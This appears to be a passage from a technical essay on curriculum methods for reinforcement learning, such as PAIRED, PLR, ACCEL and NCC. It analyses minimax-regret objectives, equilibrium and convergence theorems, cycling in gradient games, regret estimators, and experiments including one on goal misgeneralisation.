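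This partly answers the earlier worry that a student's updates ignore how the teacher will respond. For a small step, ignoring the response makes no difference if the teacher has found the worst level and measures regret correctly. If the teacher has found some other level, the student lowers its regret on that level, but F may not change.

When levels 1 and 2 both have a regret of 0.9, the student has to practise both to lower F, because practice on level 1 alone leaves F at 0.9. Monette and colleagues address this by giving the teacher an entropy bonus for spreading its choices across levels. Apart from a small minimum share for every level, the teacher's best reply is then to choose each level with a probability proportional to exp(regret/α), where α sets the size of the bonus. With regrets of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 and α = 0.1, the shares are 42%, 42% and 16%.

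The bonus replaces F with a smoother function that is never smaller than F. In this case its value is about 0.99 instead of 0.9. With N levels the difference is at most α log N, so a designer can make it as small as needed by reducing α. The smoothed function is also fixed, but the theorem covers only a fixed list of levels, so the maximum is taken over that list, which may be a tiny part of the level space.

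### Does a student with the smallest F solve every solvable level?

Dennis and colleagues give a reason for wanting a small F. Suppose that every return counts as either a success or a failure, and that the gap between the worst success and the best failure is wider than the range of returns within either group. If some policy succeeds on every level where success is possible, then every minimax regret policy does too.

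To see why, let G be the gap between the worst success and the best failure. The policy that succeeds wherever possible has a regret no larger than the difference between two successes or between two failures, and both differences are smaller than G. A minimax regret policy has the lowest possible maximum regret, so its regret is also below G on every level. Failing on a solvable level would give it a regret of at least G, so it must succeed on every solvable level.

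Later papers don't always mention these conditions. Mead and colleagues state the guarantee with its conditions on the reward, but *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* says without qualification in its introduction that a minimax regret student can solve all solvable environments.

PAIRED's own maze reward doesn't meet the conditions. A student that reaches the goal on the last permitted step earns 0.1, one that reaches it almost at once earns nearly 1, and one that fails earns 0. Rewards for success therefore vary by about 0.9, while the slowest success earns only 0.1 more than a failure.

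This could change which policy is best. Suppose one policy solves every maze but sometimes takes 220 steps where 10 would do, which gives it a regret of 0.76. Another is quick on short mazes but never solves the maze with a 72-step route, where its regret is 0.74. If neither has a higher regret elsewhere, the second policy is better under minimax regret, even though it fails on a solvable maze. A smaller time penalty would prevent this. If the return for success were 1 − 0.5 × M/250, with no discounting, every success would earn at least 0.5, and the gap between the highest and lowest returns for success would be slightly less than 0.5.

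Randomisation causes a second difficulty. In the earlier example with five levels, the policy that always earns a passing 75 has a regret of 25 on every level. A student that picks one of its five rivals at random before each episode averages 80 on every level, so its regret is 20. By minimax regret, this student is better than the one that always passes, even though it fails a fifth of the time. The success theorem holds for students that don't randomise, but the guarantee that an equilibrium exists relies on randomisation.

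A flat reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure removes both difficulties. Regret on a solvable level is then the student's failure rate, so if some policy succeeds on every solvable level, a minimax regret policy does too. But this reward would also remove the PAIRED teacher's reason to start with easy mazes, so the designer has to balance an orderly curriculum against this guarantee.

### What happens when some levels are random

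PLR trains on a mixture of replayed and new levels, so its equilibrium needs a separate analysis. Jiang and colleagues modelled it as a game with two teachers, where the first sets a share p of the training levels and the second sets the rest. Neither teacher's choices affect the other's reward, so at equilibrium each plays a best response to the student.

Their dual-curriculum theorem compares this game with an ordinary one between the student and the first teacher alone. If B is the largest difference between the rewards the two teachers could get for the same policy and level, the student and the combined levels form an approximate equilibrium of the ordinary game. Neither side could gain more than 2B(1−p) by changing alone. For PLR, the first teacher maximises regret and the second draws levels at random. If all returns lie between B⁻ and B⁺, the corollary puts the student within

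$$2\,(B^{+}-B^{-})(1-p)$$

of the smallest possible worst-case regret, R*.

The formula printed with the corollary instead puts the worst-case regret at or above R* minus the error term, which is true of every policy because R* is the minimum. Judging by the wording and the proof, Jiang and colleagues meant an upper bound, F(π) ≤ R* + 2(B⁺−B⁻)(1−p). This bound is correct but uninformative at the replay rate of one half that they used, because the error term then equals the whole range of returns, and no policy can have a larger regret.

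A direct argument gives a more useful bound. At equilibrium, no policy has a lower average regret than the student on the levels it trains on. A policy that achieves R* has an average regret of at most R* on those levels, so the student's average is at most R* too. On a share p of the levels, the regret-maximising teacher holds the student's regret at F(π), and on the rest it is at least zero. Therefore pF(π) ≤ R*, or

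$$F(\pi)\le \frac{R^*}{p}.$$

When half the levels are replays, the student's worst-case regret is at most twice the minimum. If some policy has zero regret on every level, R* is zero, and so is F as long as any of the levels are replays. So random levels can pull the student away from minimax regret at equilibrium only if no policy has zero regret on every level.

Jiang and colleagues give an example of this kind. The table shows returns for one version, in which each teacher supplies half of the levels and the student can't tell the levels apart.

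| Policy | Level 1 | Level 2 | Each of many other levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| X | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Y | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Z | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

An even mixture of W and X has a worst-case regret of 0.5, the lowest possible. But the random teacher nearly always draws one of the other levels, where W and X earn nothing, so at equilibrium the student mixes Y and Z instead. This mixture earns only 0.3 on levels 1 and 2, and its worst-case regret is 0.7.

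Robust PLR removes this pull by training only on replayed levels, which makes p equal to 1 and the error term zero. The 2021 paper's explanation reverses the meaning of p. It recommends setting p to 0, evidently using p for the share of new random levels, but in the corollary p is the regret-maximising teacher's share and the error is largest at 0. Jiang's 2023 thesis repeats the wording. The mistake doesn't affect the practical advice to train only on replays.

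Robust PLR doesn't quite fit the model, even if its scores measure regret exactly, because it chose 30% of its replays by age in the maze experiments. At most 70% were therefore chosen for regret, and the direct bound then allows a worst-case regret up to 43% above the minimum. REPAIRED's theoretical result has no error term, because both of its teachers maximise regret in the model.

### Levels from edits and other players

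*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* applies the PLR result to ACCEL in a single remark, which states that if ACCEL reaches a Nash equilibrium, the student follows a minimax regret strategy. The argument doesn't depend on where levels come from, so it still holds when ACCEL produces them by editing. But it requires that no level in Θ has higher regret than the ones ACCEL is replaying.

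ACCEL could stop changing before it reaches a Nash equilibrium. Suppose it starts from empty rooms, and no five edits to any stored maze produce one that scores high enough to enter the buffer. The buffer would then stay the same, even if a very different maze had much higher regret. A teacher that could choose any maze would gain by switching to that one, so this would not be a Nash equilibrium and the remark would not apply. The theory assigns the same F to ACCEL as to PAIRED, but ACCEL need not have minimised F when it stops finding new levels.

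*MAESTRO* extends the approach to games between two players with opposed interests. It uses regret to choose a level and an opponent together, and it has its own equilibrium guarantee. Its F would be the student's largest regret over all pairs of levels and opponents. If the opponents come from a population that grows during training, this maximum is fixed in advance only when it covers every opponent that could join.

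### Does every teacher have an objective?

The ranking theorem of Dennis and colleagues covers teachers of any kind. If we score each policy π by its expected return on Λ(π), the distribution of levels the teacher would set for it, the scores can reproduce almost any ranking of policies. In the proof, we choose Λ(π) separately for each policy, which lets us give the policy any score between its worst and best returns. We can then work up the ranking from the bottom, giving each policy a slightly higher score than the last.

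In the three-policy example, A always scores 3, B can score anything from 0 to 12, and C anything from 2 to 8. The teacher can rank C above A above B by giving C levels 1 and 2 equally often, for an average score of 5, and giving B level 1 a third of the time and level 3 otherwise, for an average of 2. Other choices produce the remaining five orders. The teacher could also put D first, although D is a poor choice by all three decision rules.

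The theorem needs a small correction for cases where returns are equal. Suppose one policy earns 0 on some levels and 1 on others, while a second always earns 1. The theorem's conditions forbid ranking the first above the second if the second's worst return is higher than the first's best. Here the two returns are equal, so the conditions allow that ranking. But no distribution of levels can give the first policy a higher score than the second, so the conditions must also exclude rankings of this kind.

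On one reading of the theorem, designing a teacher amounts to choosing a decision rule. Dennis and colleagues say they know of no seriously considered rule that their conditions exclude. Designers can then compare quite different teachers by the policies that each one's rule ranks highest.

However, a teacher that always sets the highest-regret level does not necessarily reproduce the minimax regret ranking of policies. It would give policy A level 2, for a return of 3, and policy B level 3, for a return of 0. A would then rank above B by expected return, but minimax regret ranks B above A. To reproduce the minimax regret ranking, Dennis and colleagues combine the highest-regret level with a baseline distribution that varies by policy.

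The same generality makes the claim that a teacher has an implicit objective almost trivial. PAIRED's level space includes mazes with the goal sealed off, so every policy's worst return is zero. Any ranking of the policies that solve at least one maze therefore follows from some choice of Λ, even a ranking that puts the worst navigators first.

Training also doesn't necessarily raise the score that a teacher defines. Suppose a teacher gives beginners short mazes, on which they earn 0.9, and experts long ones, on which they earn 0.6. At every stage the student raises its return on its current mazes, but its score falls from 0.9 to 0.6 because the teacher keeps changing them. Since the score can fall as the student learns, it is a poor candidate for what the process optimises.

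F is a much stronger candidate because a designer can define it without knowing anything about the teacher. The equilibrium results could therefore have been false. They show that several quite different teachers have equilibria where F is as small as possible. We could also define a score for a teacher that assigned mazes to policies arbitrarily, but only by listing its choices, and we would have no reason to expect training to improve that score.

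## Does training move towards that objective?

The equilibrium theorems do not depend on how the student and teacher change, so they hold even for a training method that never reaches equilibrium.

### A student that circles the best policy

Suppose there are two levels, and a single number x describes the student. Its regret is 2 + x on level 1 and 2 − x on level 2, so any change that helps on one level hurts on the other. Let y be the probability that the teacher sets level 1 minus the probability that it sets level 2, which lies between −1 and 1. The expected regret is then 2 + xy. The constant 2 affects neither side's choices, so we can drop it and work with

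$$f(x,y)=xy,$$

which the student lowers by changing x and the teacher raises by changing y. The student's worst case is |x|, since a teacher that always set the worse level would choose y = 1 when x is positive and y = −1 when x is negative. The worst case is smallest at x = 0, and the only equilibrium is x = 0, y = 0.

Now let both sides take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-0.1\,y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+0.1\,x_t.$$

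Each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by exactly 1.01. The table follows a run that starts at (0.5, 0).

| Step | x | y | Student's worst case | Distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 16 | −0.01 | 0.54 | **0.01** | 0.54 |
| 32 | −0.59 | −0.03 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 47 | −0.02 | −0.63 | 0.02 | 0.63 |
| 63 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
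| 79 | −0.01 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| 95 | −0.80 | −0.04 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 100 | −0.70 | −0.42 | 0.70 | **0.82** |

The student's worst case keeps rising and falling, and each peak is higher than the last. After about 140 steps, the limits on y stop the spiral from growing, but the circling continues, with |x| swinging between almost zero and about 1.1.

The teacher's delay causes this. At step 16 the student has almost reached the best policy, but the teacher is still setting level 1 most of the time because level 1 was the worse one until just before. The student keeps improving on level 1 and overshoots the best policy. Under Danskin's theorem, a student reduces its worst case by training on its worst level, but this student trains mainly on the other level for half of each circle. If the teacher had always switched immediately to the worse level, x would have reached zero in five steps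 and stayed within 0.1 of it.

Averaged over the 100 steps, x is only about −0.04, so a student that could play a mixture of its past policies would do well here, but a single neural network can't easily play such a mixture.

### A worst case that no update descends

Ordinary training of a single network follows the slope of one loss function downhill. *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues, 2018) points out that when several players each follow their own loss, there is generally no single function whose slope gives their joint update. In the game above, the joint update follows (y, −x). If this were the slope of some function g(x, y), differentiating g by x and then y would give 1, but differentiating by y and then x would give −1. The order can't matter for a smooth function, so no such g exists.

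The second derivatives of any game can be split into a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part. If only the symmetric part is present, the players are in effect descending one shared function, and they settle down as a single network would. If only the antisymmetric part is present, the players conserve a quantity, which in the game xy is half the squared distance from the equilibrium. With infinitely small steps, the student and the teacher would therefore circle at a distance of 0.5 forever. The outward drift in the table comes only from the size of the steps. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (2019) gives the same explanation with a similar example.

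Most games mix the two parts. Balduzzi and colleagues propose adding an inward correction to each update, which makes the players converge in the game xy. PAIRED's updates contain no such correction.

F still has a definite value at every step of the run above. But F is defined by the worst possible teacher, while the updates depend on the current one. The updates can therefore raise the objective as often as they lower it, even when it is fixed and every equilibrium minimises it.

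The same distinction applies when an agent trains by playing against copies of itself. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) shows that any game in which two agents compete on equal terms is the sum of two games. In the first, each agent has a rating and the higher rating wins. The second is cyclic, meaning that wins against some agents are balanced by losses to others, as in rock–paper–scissors. Self-play works well when ratings explain most results, but in a cyclic game the agent can keep beating its latest opponent without getting stronger overall. The paper describes self-play as posing and mastering a series of objectives instead of optimising a single objective chosen in advance.

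Rock–paper–scissors also has a fixed objective, which is to maximise a player's score against its worst-case opponent. A player that always chooses rock loses every game to one that always chooses paper, and players that always choose paper or scissors can be beaten in the same way. An even mixture of the three breaks even on average against every opponent. Self-play that moves from rock to paper to scissors has the worst possible worst-case score throughout, so the training is not pursuing this objective even though the game provides it.

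The decomposition doesn't apply directly to a student and a teacher, because they have different roles, but its remedy has a counterpart in PLR. In two games about dividing limited resources, agents trained against a population of earlier opponents did much better than agents trained by self-play. PLR's level buffer works rather like such a population, and Jiang and colleagues compare replay to methods that train against an opponent's past strategies. Keeping old levels probably reduces cycling, since the teacher can return to one as soon as the student starts to fail it. However, Jiang and colleagues state that they have no guarantee that PLR or REPAIRED converges to an equilibrium.

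### A version of the game that provably settles

Monette and colleagues set out to supply such a guarantee, and first argue that PAIRED is unlikely to have one. The standard convergence results require the objective to be convex (bowl-shaped) for the player that minimises and concave (dome-shaped) for the player that maximises. In PAIRED, the student's regret is not convex in the weights of its network, and the teacher's reward is not concave in the weights of the network that builds the levels. They say that optimisation theory offers little for such "nonconvex–nonconcave" games unless they have extra structure, which PAIRED lacks.

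Their solution leaves the student as it is and simplifies the teacher. Instead of building levels with a network, the teacher holds a finite list of N levels and a probability for each. Writing x for the student's weights, y for the list of probabilities and s(x) for the list of the student's regrets, the game is

$$\min_x\ \max_y\ \ y^{\mathsf T}s(x)+\alpha\,\mathcal H(y),$$

where 𝓗(y) is the entropy of the teacher's choices. The first term is expected regret, which is a flat plane in y. The entropy bonus bends the plane into a dome with a single peak, so the teacher always has exactly one best reply, and that reply changes smoothly as the student learns.

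In the two-level game, an entropy bonus of weight α acts almost exactly like a penalty of αy²/2 on the teacher when y is near 0. With α = 0.5 and the same steps of 0.1, the run from (0.5, 0) spirals inwards, and after 100 steps |x| is about 0.07 instead of 0.70. The bonus has to be large enough for the step size, and at this step size any α below 0.1 would still let the run spiral outwards.

The other ingredient is a much larger learning rate for the teacher than for the student. This keeps the teacher close to its best reply, so the student nearly always trains on the levels that are currently worst for it. In the two-level game without the bonus, raising the teacher's step to 1 and lowering the student's to 0.01 shrinks the long-run swings of |x| from about 1.1 to about 0.11. Different rates alone make the circle smaller but don't shrink it to a point, which the bonus does.

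The theorem assumes that episodes have a maximum length, that rewards are bounded, that the student's network responds smoothly to changes in its weights, and that every action and every level on the list keeps some minimum probability. It also requires a score such as regret, for which the teacher gains exactly what the student loses. If the learning rates and the amount of data per step are set correctly, then for any tolerance ε, training finds weights x* at which

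$$\left\lVert \nabla_x \max_y \big[\,y^{\mathsf T}s(x^*)+\alpha\,\mathcal H(y)\,\big]\right\rVert<\varepsilon .$$

The slope of the smoothed worst case is almost zero there. Halving ε at least quadruples the bound on the number of steps.

This was the first convergence guarantee in the field, and it covers any starting weights. But a near-zero slope doesn't guarantee low worst-case regret. If a student almost never reaches the goal in any maze on the list, small changes to its weights hardly alter its returns, so the slope is tiny even though its regret on a short maze is above 0.9. This student meets the theorem's convergence criterion, as does one that solves every maze. In Flint's terms, the target set may be quite large, which makes reaching it weaker evidence of optimisation.

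The guarantee is also for the best iterate, meaning that at least one policy during training meets the condition, but later policies may not. In the first spiral, the policy at step 16 was within 0.013 of the best one, but the policy at step 100 was 0.70 away. Picking out the good policy afterwards would require measuring the worst case at each step. Monette and colleagues leave convergence of the final policy to future work.

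### Where the working algorithm leaves the proof

The algorithm that Monette and colleagues actually recommend, called NCC, breaks several of these assumptions, because keeping to them made performance worse.

The most important change is that NCC usually draws new levels at every iteration and swaps them in for low-scoring ones, as PLR does, since many of the mazes on a fixed random list may be useless for training. The proof doesn't apply when levels are swapped, because each swap changes which levels the maximum is taken over. The function that training is supposed to descend may then go up even if the student hasn't changed.

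NCC can also replace regret with learnability, a score that is highest when the student succeeds half the time. The game is then no longer zero-sum, because a student that goes from never solving a level to solving it half the time raises both its own return and the teacher's score. The guarantee doesn't cover such games. NCC also trains the student with PPO and an adaptive optimiser, while the proof uses plain gradient steps. In the settings listed for XLand-Minigrid, one of the three test environments, the entropy weight is zero, which removes the strict concavity that the proof depends on.

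The experiments compared NCC with domain randomisation, PLR and a method that samples for learnability, using ten runs of each. Their results differ in what they imply for F:

| Environment | Result for NCC | Score behind the result |
|---|---|---|
| Minigrid mazes, 60 walls | Higher solve rate on test mazes, and much the best on the hardest solvable levels | Exact regret |
| XLand-Minigrid, grid worlds with varying rules and goals | Considerably higher solve rate than earlier methods | Learnability only |
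| Craftax, a game of survival and crafting | Better than the best earlier curriculum method, about level with sampling for learnability | Learnability, extended to graded returns |

The best evidence that training can move towards F comes from Minigrid, the only environment in which the researchers could compute regret exactly. Its test on the hardest solvable levels approximates a worst case. A teacher that targeted regret did best on that test by a wide margin, although learnability had generally seemed the better score for learning. Monette and colleagues suggest that the final policy may be robust because the student and teacher have opposing objectives.

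The gains in XLand-Minigrid, the largest in the paper, provide little evidence about F. They appeared only with learnability, so neither the score nor the theorem connects them to minimax regret. In Craftax, NCC did better with a fixed list of levels than with a changing one, which is consistent with the proof. Monette and colleagues give a more ordinary explanation, that most random Craftax levels are already good. The Craftax test levels also come from the same distribution as the random training levels.

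### The student that fell behind

PAIRED collapsed in the car-racing tests without circling. According to Jiang and colleagues, the teacher exploited the antagonist's advantage over the student, and the tracks gradually got simpler.

Mediratta and colleagues examined how this happens. Early in training, the teacher finds tracks on which the antagonist happens to do better. The student's average return then stays below the antagonist's for the rest of the run. After about two million steps the tracks become much simpler, but the antagonist still does well on them and the student still doesn't, so the teacher is still rewarded for producing them. After five million steps, the student can't drive round a simple circular track that the antagonist handles easily, although both agents use the same learning algorithm and train on the same tracks.

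The teacher is following its reward correctly, since a simple track that the student fails and the antagonist completes has both a large estimated regret and a large true regret. PAIRED does reasonably well here on the prediction test, because someone who knew the student's weakness could have predicted a run of easy tracks. But it fails the convergence test. The student no longer learns anything from practising on the right levels, so its worst-case regret stays high. Monette and colleagues' theorem also allows this kind of flat spot.

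Mediratta and colleagues found a different problem in the mazes, where the teacher gradually settled on a narrow range of designs before training ended. When the wall budget varied between 0 and 60, its mazes grew emptier as training went on, the reverse of the progression reported in 2020.

They tried three remedies. The first was an entropy bonus, which rewards the teacher and both agents for varying their actions. The second was behavioural cloning, in which the student learns partly by imitating the antagonist, or the two imitate each other. The third replaced the trained teacher with ACCEL's random editor but kept the gap between the agents as the score. The table gives average solve rates over twelve test mazes for students trained with 25 walls, with five runs per method.

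| Method | Average solve rate |
|---|---|
| PAIRED | 0.24 |
| PAIRED, student imitates antagonist | 0.18 |
| PAIRED, agents imitate each other | 0.18 |
| PAIRED with entropy bonus | 0.45 |
| PAIRED with entropy bonus, agents imitate each other | 0.39 |
| PAIRED with entropy bonus, student imitates antagonist | 0.59 |
| Robust PLR | **0.64** |

Imitation did not help without the entropy bonus, perhaps because an agent gains little by copying another that has learned almost nothing. Imitation also narrows the gap between the agents whether or not either performs well, and that gap is the teacher's only reward. With the bonus, one-way imitation brought PAIRED close to robust PLR. In car racing, the bonus combined with two-way imitation beat robust PLR by a clear margin. In mazes with up to 60 walls, the bonus alone worked best. The random editor did worse than the bonus in those mazes, and on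 the walking robot it beat ordinary PAIRED but not ACCEL.

These repairs left PAIRED's equilibrium theorem unchanged, but its results more than doubled in the mazes and went from very poor to excellent in racing. The improvement came from terms that do not appear in F. The best combination also varied between environments, which suggests that the designer has to find out by trial how to keep training moving towards the objective.

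### Three findings that bear less on F than they seem to

Students trained with PAIRED learned to solve the longest mazes when they trained on the ordinary maze reward rather than on regret. In theory the two rewards are equivalent, because increasing the return on a level reduces regret by the same amount, so this result is compatible with the idea that PAIRED minimises regret.

The two kinds of training did differ in practice, because of how Dennis and colleagues computed the regret reward. Subtracting the other agent's best return at the end of an episode would often have punished the student for reaching the goal, so they spread the subtraction over the 250 steps allowed and took off one share for each step the agent used. Suppose the antagonist's best run takes 50 steps and earns 0.82. Ignoring discounting, a student that cuts its time from 100 steps to 50 gains 0.18 in ordinary reward,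 and its regret falls by the same amount. Its regret reward rises by 0.34, because it also avoids 50 shares of the subtraction. The ordinary reward was therefore the more faithful way to minimise regret, and its success is not evidence against F.

Random levels pose a more serious difficulty. In theory, a student should train only on levels chosen for high regret, since random ones can pull it away from a minimax regret policy. But Monette and colleagues report that in practice, selection methods tend to work best when the student also trains on some unselected levels. In direct comparisons, robust PLR, which trains only on replayed levels, significantly outperformed ordinary PLR in 2021 but did worse in the *JaxUED* mazes with up to 60 walls.

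These comparisons mostly measure average success on a set of test levels. Random levels could easily raise that average while making the worst case worse, as in the earlier example where the random teacher drew the student towards policies that earned a little on many levels. The theorem also concerns equilibrium, and a student still far from it may benefit from more varied practice. The finding gives designers who want good average results a reason to depart from minimax regret. Testing whether random levels also raise F would require comparing the students on their worst levels, with regret measured exactly.

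However, PAIRED did worse in the variants that break the proof's assumption about coordination. This supports F only slightly, because the variants also changed the regret estimate, though the evidence is a little stronger given that Dennis and colleagues had hoped the variants would do better. They were concerned that a single antagonist might get stuck and limit how complex the mazes could become, so they designed the variants to address this.

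### Rare levels that separate two goals

A better test would vary something that affects other objectives but does not affect F. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind, although its purpose was to study goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains capable in new situations but pursues a goal other than the one its designer intended.

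In their simplest environment, a mouse earns a reward for finding cheese in a maze. The cheese is usually in the top left corner, so "go to the corner" works nearly as well in training as "go to the cheese". Only levels with the cheese elsewhere distinguish the intended goal from this proxy. If those levels make up 1% of training levels and returns lie between 0 and 1, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 in average return, and training could easily fail to correct it. But its regret on one of those rare levels can be close to 1.

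Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove both halves of this contrast. Suppose training brings average return to within ε of its maximum. If distinguishing levels make up a share of at most ε of the training levels, a policy that follows the proxy can meet that standard. But if training brings the largest regret to within ε of its minimum, the student's return is within ε of the best possible on any mixture of levels, however rare they were in training. This is because the student in this model sees the whole level, so some policy has zero regret everywhere. The minimum is therefore zero, and the student's regret is at most ε on every level.

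F is a maximum over the level space, so it doesn't depend on how often the random generator produces each level. If training minimised F, the share of distinguishing levels would make no difference to the final student. The experiments varied this share from one in 100,000 to one in ten, added comparisons at zero and 100%, and then tested the students only on distinguishing levels.

Domain randomisation behaved as expected for a method that maximises an average. When the cheese was usually in the corner, students followed the proxy until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training. The threshold was also about 10% in a more complicated task with keys and chests, but about 1% in a maze where the cheese usually sat on a dish and the proxy was to go to the dish.

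Robust PLR and ACCEL used the same generators, but in nearly every case their teachers set distinguishing levels more often than the generators produced them. This usually changed what the students learned. In the corner task, every regret-based method taught the intended goal when distinguishing levels made up 1% of the generator's output, and some did so at even lower shares. The teachers had no information about the two goals. They chose the distinguishing levels because the student did badly on them, which is good evidence for regret under the prediction test.

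The amplification had limits. As distinguishing levels became rarer, the teachers set fewer of them, and each method failed in at least some settings once their share fell low enough. At a share of one in 100,000, robust PLR has to draw about 100,000 levels to see one distinguishing level. ACCEL can make many similar levels once it has one, and it was generally more robust. In the main experiments, its edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When the researchers allowed edits that could, ACCEL could teach the intended goal even if the generator never produced a distinguishing level.

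The students' behaviour therefore depended on the generator, which it shouldn't have if training had reached the minimum of F. It depended on the generator much less than under domain randomisation, so selecting levels by regret had moved the students towards that minimum. They moved further when the teacher could search more of the level space.

The keys and chests task was the exception. Most training levels there had three keys and ten chests, while the distinguishing levels had ten keys and three chests, so a mouse that had learned to value keys for their own sake wasted time collecting them. ACCEL normally estimated regret from the best return the student had achieved on a level. High returns were hard to reach by luck when chests were scarce, so the estimate was too low on the distinguishing levels. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation, and its wide search seems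 to have made the problem worse than it was for robust PLR. When the researchers instead gave ACCEL the true maximum return for each level, computed by a separate program, it taught the intended goal in all three environments at every share above zero that they tested.

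## Do the scores used in practice measure regret?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues could give ACCEL the true maximum return because a graph algorithm can solve their small grid worlds. Most tasks have no such solver, and the general way to find the best return on a level is to train a new agent on that level alone. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method called FARR that does this. Each regret value then requires a whole training run, so with fixed compute the designer must choose between good estimates for a few levels and poor estimates for many. PLR may try half a million mazes in one run, so it has to score each maze after running the agent on it only briefly.

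### Two estimates that need only the student

PAIRED estimates the best return with a second agent. PLR and ACCEL usually use one of two scores that Jiang and colleagues proposed in 2021. Both scores depend on the student's value function, a network trained alongside the policy to predict how much reward the student will still collect from a given situation. V(s_t) denotes its prediction at step t.

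The first score is positive value loss (PVL). At each step it compares what followed with what the student had predicted, keeps the difference if it is positive, and counts zero otherwise. The score is the average over the T steps of the episode:

$$\text{PVL}=\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T}\max\Big(\sum_{k=t}^{T}(\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\delta_k,\;0\Big),\qquad \delta_k=r_k+\gamma V(s_{k+1})-V(s_k).$$

Here r_k is the reward at step k, γ is the discount factor, and λ sets how far ahead the comparison looks. If γ and λ are both 1, the inner sum is the return from step t onwards minus V(s_t). PVL therefore measures how far the student's return exceeds its value estimate. Jiang and colleagues call it "highly biased" as an estimate of regret, because the return comes from the student's current policy, which may be far from the best. Mead and colleagues add that returns on the hardest levels tend to fall below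 the value estimate, and PVL ignores these shortfalls.

The second score, maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC), replaces the current return with R_max, the highest return the student has ever earned on the level:

$$\text{MaxMC}=\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T}\big(R_{\max}-V(s_t)\big).$$

This score is closer to the definition of regret, using the student's best past run in place of the best policy. But R_max, like the antagonist's best run in PAIRED, can stay far below the best possible return until the student has had a good run. Any error in V also carries over directly into the score.

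### Four levels and their rankings

Suppose a student earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no discounting. No policy can solve level 1. Level 2 is solvable, but the student has never solved it. The student solves level 3 half the time and level 4 in 95% of attempts. Learnability, p(1−p), depends only on the student's success rate p and is not intended to estimate regret.

The table also gives PVL (averaged over many runs, with λ = 1) and MaxMC in two cases. In the first, the student correctly predicts its success rate on each level. In the second, it can't tell the levels apart, so it predicts the average of its four success rates, 0.36, on all of them. For simplicity, the prediction stays the same throughout a run.

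| Level | True regret | Learnability | MaxMC, correct predictions | PVL, correct predictions | MaxMC, same prediction everywhere | PVL, same prediction everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsolvable | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.36 | 0 |
| 2. Solvable, never solved | **1** | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.36 | 0 |
| 3. Solved half the time | 0.5 | **0.25** | **0.5** | **0.25** | **0.64** | 0.32 |
| 4. Solved 95% of the time | 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.05 | 0.0475 | **0.64** | **0.61** |

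A teacher that knew the true regret would set level 2. Every other score in the table is the same for level 2 as for the unsolvable level, because the student's record on the two is identical. A teacher using learnability, or either estimate with correct predictions, would start with level 3. It would set level 2 only if practice on other levels taught the student enough to succeed on level 2 occasionally.

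With correct predictions, MaxMC equals true regret on levels 3 and 4, and PVL equals learnability on all four levels. When the student predicts a return of 0.36 on every level, MaxMC no longer distinguishes level 3 from level 4, and PVL ranks the nearly mastered level first because the student beats that prediction more often there. The same formula can therefore produce a sensible curriculum or a nearly useless one, depending on how well the student predicts its own returns.

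MaxMC also depends on whether the student has already succeeded by luck. If the student's true success rate on level 2 were 1%, its regret there would be 0.99. With correct predictions, MaxMC would be −0.01 before the first success and 0.99 after it, even if the policy had not changed. Robust PLR would probably discard such a level after its first brief test, before the student had succeeded on it.

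### What the scores select

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested whether the two estimates identify levels where the student still has something to learn. They built JaxNav, a simulation in which a wheeled robot uses laser range readings to drive around obstacles to a goal. They took the best student from several PLR runs that used MaxMC, and collected 2,500 random levels, divided evenly into ten bins by the student's success rate. They ran the student on these levels again and compared each estimate with success rate and learnability.

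MaxMC did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with success rate. PVL correlated weakly with learnability, but its scores varied so much that levels the student had already mastered often scored as high as levels it solved only sometimes. On solvable levels, regret falls as success rises, so a score that rises with success moves in the opposite direction from regret.

Rutherford and colleagues suspect the student's value predictions are the cause, since a robot with such a limited view can't easily predict how it will do on a level. The last two columns of the table show how this could happen. This may also explain why regret-based teachers did much better in the cheese mazes, where the student saw the whole maze and Abdel Sadek and colleagues subtracted its measured average return instead of a prediction.

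The correlations come from one trained student in one environment, but the contents of the level buffers are consistent with them. For PLR and ACCEL, with either score, the student's median success rate on stored levels was between 95% and 100%, averaged over training. Average learnability was 0.01 or 0.02, out of a possible 0.25. The high success rates are stronger evidence that the teachers failed to select high-regret levels. Low learnability alone would not show this, because a solvable level that the student always fails has a learnability of zero and a regret of 1.

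### Sampling for Learnability

Rutherford and colleagues' method, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), directly measures the student's success rate, p, on each level. By default, it draws 5,000 random levels, runs the student on each for 2,000 steps, and keeps the 1,000 with the highest p(1−p). For the next 50 training updates, half of the student's levels come from this set and half are new random ones. Then SFL discards the set and draws again. The settings varied between environments, and in JaxNav the student trained only on selected levels. The extra runs need no gradient calculations, and a graphics processor can do thousands at once, so SFL took only slightly longer than PLR in single-robot JaxNav (46 minutes compared with 42).

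Researchers usually report average success on a few hand-designed levels, which is a poor measure of the worst case. Rutherford and colleagues instead drew 10,000 random solvable levels, ran each student ten times on every one, and picked out the fraction on which that student did worst. They then ran the student again on those levels, because some of the poor results would have been bad luck. The average success in the second round is a form of conditional value at risk, a measure from finance that averages over the worst outcomes. It is much closer to the largest regret than an ordinary average is, though it can still miss levels that random sampling rarely produces.

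In JaxNav with one robot, all the methods did about equally well over the full 10,000 levels, but SFL was clearly better on the worst ones. In the mazes, the methods performed similarly on hand-designed tests, but SFL did best on the worst cases. SFL also did best in JaxNav with four robots and in XLand-Minigrid.

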